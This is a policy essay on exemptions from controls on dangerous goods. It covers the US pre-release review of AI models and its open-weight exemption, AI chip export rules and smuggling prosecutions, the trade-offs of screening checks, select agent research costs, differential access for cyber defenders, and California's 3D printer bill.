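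Some reports, including Hess (2026), *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, present the exemption for open-weight models as one for American companies. It would cover models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that it also covers Chinese models. These accounts are compatible because the exemption depends on how a developer distributes a model, not on where the developer is based.

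### Should open models be exempt?

Supporters of the exemption think open models are valuable and that regulation would slow them down. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said they have a "tremendous role", and that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open models improve AI's security and long-term development. Nvidia makes such models and sells the chips that run them, so Huang has a commercial interest in the policy. Another argument for the exemption is practical, since officials with limited staff might reasonably review the strongest models first, and open models did not yet match the most advanced American closed ones when the framework was settled.

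Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. It relies on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K3, has little reason to submit a model to American officials for a month. The government would have to use other powers, such as restrictions on who may buy or host Chinese models.

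Critics reply that the exemption favours those models anyway. An American company with a closed model may wait 30 days while a Chinese competitor releases an open one without delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American systems could make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable, and asked for legislation to make testing permanent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, which would also place the same burden on Anthropic's competitors.

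The safety objection seems stronger than the commercial one. The government could have Fable 5 withdrawn from every user within hours because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled or could cut off. Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. A review before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because it is the last chance to stop the model from spreading. Such a review matters less while open models are well behind closed ones, but that gap can close. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5.

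The exemption also lets a developer avoid the review by publishing the model's weights. Few companies would do this with their most valuable model just to save 30 days, because they would lose control over who can run it. They are more likely to try a borderline approach, such as publishing weights under a restrictive licence or keeping back their best version. Whether such a release counts as open depends on a definition the public has not seen.

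Officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the policy later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

### What the government has not published

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

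On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of them:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, from May, is the record the government cites on its legal authority.
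- The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before its release.

The government's grounds include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. It argues that the partners' names come from customer lists that the companies supplied in confidence.

A fair argument for keeping part of this secret is that adversaries could learn from a published hacking test what the government looks for, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Semafor offers a more forgiving explanation for the lack of detail, that officials have not yet developed a method.

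The missing criteria for trusted partners matter most here, because trusted partners are exempt from the wait that applies to everyone else. A bank left off the list cannot find out what it would need to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models exceed it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models independently. Using these centres would add time and cost, though many already have secure facilities and government contracts.

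### The chip rule that never took full effect

Commerce had few existing powers over AI models in June 2026, partly because the Trump administration had abandoned a rule that would have supplied one. The outgoing Biden administration had issued that rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025. The diffusion rule, as it is usually called, would have created a control category for the weights of the most powerful closed models, with an exemption for weights that anyone could already download. However, it mainly covered the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI.

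The rule sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan | Few restrictions |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Saudi Arabia | A licence for large orders, and a national cap of roughly 50,000 top chips through 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Licences normally refused |

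These controls had several exceptions. Companies that met strict security requirements could apply for a status that let them build large data centres outside the national caps. Another exception, meant for buyers such as universities and hospitals, covered small orders. Each recipient could obtain computing power equal to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national cap. Such orders required only notice to the government.

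An order that counted as small could therefore be worth tens of millions of dollars. Critics predicted that smugglers would set up shell companies and buy up to the limit through each one. Thirty such companies in one country could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than the entire national cap. This is the same aggregation problem as with cold tablets, on a much larger scale. The notices would have let officials add up each company's purchases, but might not have shown that the same person controlled all thirty.

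The Trump administration considered lowering the limit to about 500 chips, then dropped the whole rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it, but the practical result for chip sellers is the same. The exception for small orders never operated, so there is no evidence of how many people would have abused it.

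### The chip rules since then

Controls from 2022 and 2023 stayed in force after the withdrawal. They require exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia and some other countries, and to companies headquartered in China even if the chips go elsewhere. Exports to close allies are largely exempt, which gives buyers in China a reason to order through companies in countries with lighter rules.

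Commerce relaxed its policy for China itself in January 2026. It now decides case by case whether to license chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, instead of normally refusing. The exporter must certify that the sale will not cause a shortage for American customers, and sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must have procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and may not use them for military purposes. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips remain subject to the stricter policy.

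The government also takes 25% of the value of these sales. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, complained in CyberScoop that the same bureau that stopped Anthropic's Fable and Mythos had a permissive policy on high-end chips for China "in exchange for a cut of the take".

Remote use creates a gap for chips as well as models. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country, because the Commerce Department has generally not treated remote access as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such access.

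Enforcement has been uneven. In July 2026, the export-control bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. It had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global. Also in July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, though his accusation is not a court finding.

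### Two smuggling cases

The Justice Department has obtained convictions for chip smuggling. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the department's announcement that December, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their recipients. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments to China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026.

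In the same announcement, prosecutors described charges against two other men and alleged that one of them and his associates had bought chips through intermediaries by falsely claiming that the customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Hsu's guilty plea does not prove those allegations.

On the day of the announcement, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Hsu's conduct was still unlawful, because he had no licence and the buyers had no approval. But Trump's decision may weaken the deterrent if smugglers come to expect that forbidden chips will soon be permitted.

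In March 2026, prosecutors in New York announced a much larger case, charging a co-founder of an American server manufacturer and two other men with conspiring to break export-control law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The indictment covers about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company presented itself as the end user while the defendants arranged for many of the servers to go on to China, including more than $500 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. At the time of the announcement, two of the men were under arrest and the third was a fugitive.

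The alleged lie resembles the one in the Karni case, in which a dealer named a hospital that had not ordered anything. But a telephone call would not have exposed this one, because the company in Southeast Asia had placed the orders and would have confirmed them. Someone had to check in person whether the servers were still there. According to the indictment, the defendants prepared for this by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for the auditors to find.

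## Which checks narrow an exemption, and what do they cost legitimate users?

Officials need to know which abuse they expect before they choose a check, because a check that catches one abuse may miss another. For example, an auditor who visits a warehouse may discover that a customer has shipped its servers abroad, but not that thirty small buyers have the same owner. The table rates eight checks against false status, false purpose, splitting (dividing a large purchase into small ones) and later diversion. The ratings are rough judgements from cases such as those of Harris, Karni and the buyers of cold tablets, because nobody has measured all these checks against one another.

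| Check | False status | False purpose | Splitting | Later diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Stops few liars | Stops few liars | Only if the form asks about other purchases | No |
| Proof from an independent source | Good | Good if a third party can confirm the need | No | No |
| Approval limited to a named use | Little | Good if each request must match the approval | Only with a shared running total | Only if someone checks the use |
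| Expiry | Catches people who have lost their status | Some, at renewal | No | Limits how long it can continue |
| Shared purchase records | Little | Some, if the total is implausible | Good | Some, if purchases exceed the buyer's needs |
| Monitoring after approval | Some | Some, but often too late | Within one supplier | Good if the supplier can see the use |
| Undercover testing | Shows whether sellers miss it | Shows whether sellers miss it | Shows whether sellers miss it | Little |
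| Penalties | Deter if the lie is provable | Weaker, because intent is hard to prove | Only if the law forbids splitting | Deter if someone can trace the goods |

### What each check asks of honest users

An attestation takes a few minutes to complete, whether the buyer is honest or lying. Its main value comes later, when a prosecutor can cite a signed false statement.

Applicants without the right records, such as an honest firm in its first year, find it harder to provide independent proof. When approval covers only a named use, scientists have to apply again if their research changes direction, as it often does.

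In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a scheme that would give developers less reason to lie about a system's purpose. They would sort AI systems into three tiers, and a developer's stated purpose could move a system to a stricter tier but never to a looser one. A powerful model offered "for education" would still count as powerful. But the top tier is reserved for "vetted organizations and purposes", so somebody must still decide who may use it, and that vetting has the same weaknesses as before.

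When exemptions expire, each user must be reviewed again, but this achieves little if the user just signs the same form. Even a proper reinvestigation may change nothing, as the NRC argues about people with access to radioactive sources.

Shared purchase records are the best defence against splitting purchases, and each entry takes an honest buyer little time. But they reduce privacy, since they show who takes which medicine or which sites hold dangerous material. Monitoring also reduces privacy, and it works only where the supplier can see what the customer does, which is possible with an AI model but not with a gas cylinder.

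Undercover testing places almost no burden on honest users, so it is odd that regulators use it so little. GAO made too few test purchases of radioactive material to estimate how often a false buyer would succeed. If a regulator sent 100 false orders to randomly chosen sellers and 20 of them shipped, it could estimate the failure rate at 20%, give or take about eight percentage points.

Penalties mostly affect people who break the rules, but complicated rules can also frighten people who try to follow them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes a survey of American scientists who work with select agents, many of whom feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

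### Why rare misuse makes strict screening expensive

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to something dangerous, and 10 of them are malicious. A check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It stops nine of the 10 malicious applicants but also rejects about 5,000 honest ones, roughly 555 for each malicious applicant it stops.

Now suppose 1,000 of the applicants are malicious and nothing else changes. The check stops 900 of them and refuses 4,950 honest people, or five to six for each malicious one stopped. The check is no more accurate than before, and it wrongly refuses about as many people because the number of honest applicants has hardly changed, but there are now a hundred times as many malicious people to catch.

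When misuse is rare, a refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the person refused is malicious. In the original example, fewer than 1 in 500 rejected applicants are malicious.

Stricter screening can still be worthwhile. Suppose a tougher check catches 99% of malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 15% of honest ones. On average, it lets in 0.1 malicious applicants instead of 1, but refuses 10,000 more honest ones. If each wrongful refusal costs $1,000 in lost work, the total is about $10 million. That is a good price for keeping out someone who might start an epidemic, but a poor one for keeping out someone who would have made one batch of drugs.

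Officials can reduce wrongful refusals by reviewing applicants who fail the first check instead of refusing them automatically. DNA suppliers do this when their software flags an order and staff investigate the customer. If reviewers cleared 95% of the 5,000 honest applicants, about 250 would lose access. At two hours each, the reviews would take more than 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five to six people. Reviewers might also wrongly clear one of the nine malicious applicants, so two would gain access instead of one.

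The 90% figure also holds only if each person applies once. If every attempt has a separate 10% chance of success, someone who tries seven suppliers has a 52% chance of getting past at least one. Suppliers could share lists of people they have refused, but then one supplier's mistake could lead all of them to refuse an honest applicant.

### What select agent rules cost researchers

These numbers are invented, and real measurements of the burden on honest users are rare. One of the few such measurements covers the American controls on select agents, which Congress tightened after the 2001 anthrax letters.

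Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, studied scientific papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They compared output before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a control. They also separated work that needed live, virulent microbes from work that did not, since the rules affect the first kind much more. Morse reports the number of research papers for each million dollars of funding:

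| Microbe | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

Output per dollar also fell for *Klebsiella*, the control, which shows that research in general was becoming more expensive. If it had fallen only as much for the two select agents, there would have been about 11 anthrax papers and 9 Ebola papers per million dollars. The actual figures were 3 for anthrax and 6 for Ebola, so a large gap remains for anthrax and a smaller one for Ebola.

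Total funding rose, more papers appeared each year and new scientists joined the field, although many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but declined in some anthrax research. Dias and colleagues also checked whether a few large institutions were taking over the field, and found that research had spread to more institutions.

The rules probably account for some of the lost efficiency. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says some scientists reported that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Others had spent research money on guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that getting clearance to enter a high-containment laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months, though the Army had also added its own requirements.

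But the study cannot show how much of the fall the rules caused. Morse notes that it did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high containment. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants. Morse worked at the CDC and helped lead the committee that designed the original rules, so he had a reason to defend them, but these are fair objections. The anthrax letters also brought a surge of funding at about the same time as the new laws. Laboratories may need years to turn that money into papers, and *Klebsiella* is a poor control for this delay because it was not a bioterrorism priority.

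The benefit is harder to measure than the cost. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of select agents and one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. Without comparable figures from before the rules, we can't tell how much the rules contributed to this record. In the survey that found so much worry about accidental violations, 93% of the scientists said the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the background check as the most effective part of the controls.

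A 2010 executive order reserved the strictest security for a top tier of agents, to match the burden to the danger. The tier began with 13 agents, and officials have changed it only twice since, adding one agent each time, according to *Trimming tiers*. The law requires them to review the whole list of select agents at least every two years, but they have published criteria only for moving an agent into the top tier, not for moving one out.

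### Selling exemptions to careful users

The studies of select agents measure what happens when careful and careless users face the same rules. An economist would say that a uniform penalty deters careful users too much, because they would rarely cause harm, and may deter careless ones too little. Mungan (2011), in *Welfare Enhancing Regulation Exemptions*, proposes letting firms buy an exemption. A firm that bought one would pay no fine for a harmless violation, but would still pay the penalty if it caused harm.

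Mungan gives the example of an accounting rule meant to prevent fraud. The fine for breaking the rule is $200,000, the fine for fraud is $1 million, and officials detect half the cases of each. Employees have a 30% chance of committing fraud if Firm A ignores the rule, and a 10% chance if Firm B does.

The pass saves a firm only the fine for a harmless violation. It is worth $70,000 to Firm A (a 70% chance of no fraud × a 50% chance of detection × the $200,000 fine) and $90,000 to Firm B, whose violations are more likely to be harmless. If a pass costs $80,000, only Firm B has a reason to buy one. The firms' choices then reveal which is safer without an official having to investigate.

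Normally the government has to limit the fine for a harmless violation, or careful firms will spend too much on complying. Once those firms can buy passes, the best policy in Mungan's model is to set the maximum fine for anyone who breaks the rule without one.

Mungan expects passes to be most worthwhile where a rule prevents extreme harm, because such rules are expensive to follow. This may be true for a large corporate fraud, but the argument fails for a catastrophe that costs far more than the offender can pay. Suppose a laboratory that skips a safety rule has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, but if the laboratory owns only $5 million, its expected penalty is at most $500. Mungan's model allows for offenders who cannot pay in full, but this penalty is far too small to make the laboratory careful.

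The model also leaves out people who want to cause harm. It assumes that violators are trying to save money, and Mungan excludes criminal attempts for that reason. A terrorist might willingly pay $80,000 for a pass that stopped officials from intervening before an attack. Finally, officials must be able to observe the harm and tell who caused it. Mungan accepts that this requirement rules out many environmental regulations, and it could also rule out an outbreak that nobody can trace to a laboratory.

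Part of the argument still holds if officials can identify low-risk users without selling anything. Exempting those users lets lawmakers set harsher penalties for the rest with less risk of punishing useful work.

### Giving defenders access first

The screening example covered only the harm to the people refused. In cybersecurity, refusing an honest applicant also harms other people. If the team that maintains a widely used program cannot use an AI model to find the program's flaws, everyone who runs the program remains exposed to them.

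Differential access is a strategy for releasing AI models with hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It offers a developer three options:

- **Promote access.** The developer releases a low-risk capability widely, and may pay or help defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** For a riskier capability, the developer gives users more as it verifies more about them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programmes broadly follow this approach.
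- **Deny by default.** Only a few defenders receive the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would let a small gang attack like a well-funded government.

The choice depends first on how capable the model is. The developer rates the model by its highest score on any hacking skill, so a model that is an expert in one area and an apprentice in most others counts as an expert. The developer then considers how well each defender could use and protect the model, and how many other people depend on that defender. An operating system maker ranks high on both, while a rural water utility may be critical to its customers but have no security staff.

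The case for giving defenders access first is that attackers will probably get similar abilities anyway, by waiting for open-weight models to catch up, stealing a model or developing one. If the developer refuses everyone in the meantime, defenders lose time they could have spent fixing flaws. One fix to a common program can protect millions of users who never applied for access.

This reasoning depends on how quickly defenders can act. Two months of early access helps a company that can fix its software and update every customer within a week much more than it helps a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment. The argument is also weaker in biology, where developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a program.

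Early access also makes the chosen defenders targets, because an attacker who steals one of their accounts gets the model too. And it can widen the security gap between large companies and the schools, clinics and utilities that criminals already attack. A developer can partly compensate for this by choosing defenders whose work protects those organisations, such as their software suppliers.

The developer or a government could also keep the strongest model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. A school would then get the results without needing the staff to run the model or the paperwork to qualify for it. Diversion would be much harder, because no customer would have access. The operator would still have to confirm that each network's owner had agreed to the test, and could test only a limited number of networks.

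### California tries doing without an industrial exemption

Lawmakers can prevent false claims to an exemption by not offering one. In September 2026, California passed a law that may eventually require 3D printers to check each design and refuse to print guns or the devices that convert them into machine guns. While drafting it, legislators removed an exemption for industrial printers.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the June version of the bill exempted printers made for and sold only to aerospace, biomedical, automotive or certain engineering companies, or government contractors. Manufacturers of other printers would have had to attest that each model contained the blocking technology. A seller who broke the rules could have faced a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

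Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that legislators dropped the industrial exemption, the compulsory attestations and the penalty in August. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the requirement depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards. If ASTM publishes a standard that shows the technology is feasible, California's Department of Justice will have two years to issue rules. A year after that, it will become unlawful to sell a printer without the technology. If ASTM published in mid-2027 and the department took the full two years, the ban would start in 2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop looking for one, and the ban may never start.

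Without the industrial exemption, a seller does not have to decide whether a customer is really an engineering company, and nobody can get an unrestricted printer by registering as one. But manufacturers will have to add the technology to machines that never print anything like a gun, and they will probably pass on the cost.

Blocked jobs may cost industrial users more than the blocking technology does. Suppose a factory prints 1,000 parts a day and the software wrongly blocks one design in a thousand. The factory loses about one job a day, even if nobody there has ever tried to print a weapon. The screening problem recurs here because almost every design is harmless. The June bill would have required standards for how often the software could block harmless designs or allow weapon designs. The final law lets the department decide what its performance standards cover.

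Hobbyists and schools would have faced these burdens under either version. The consultant David Tobin, interviewed in *Why California’s 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry*, named both groups, along with small businesses and shared workshops. The digital rights group EFF objected that legislators had not dealt with the risks to privacy, speech and consumer rights. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists an aerospace firm and several community workshops among the opponents.

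The rule may not end up covering industrial machines. Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026), a statement from the gun-control group that sponsored the bill, describes the bill as covering "consumer 3D printers", but the final text does not limit it to those.

The one remaining exemption, for film and theatre props, may be easier to abuse under its new wording. The June version covered printers made for and sold only to prop studios, a condition a seller could check against its customer list. The exemption now depends on use instead, covering printers "used exclusively" for making props, and a seller cannot know how a buyer will use a printer.

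The department may create further exceptions if they fit the law's purpose. Manufacturers of industrial printers have reason to ask it to restore theirs. The department would then have to decide what proof a seller should require from a customer who claims to be an aerospace company.
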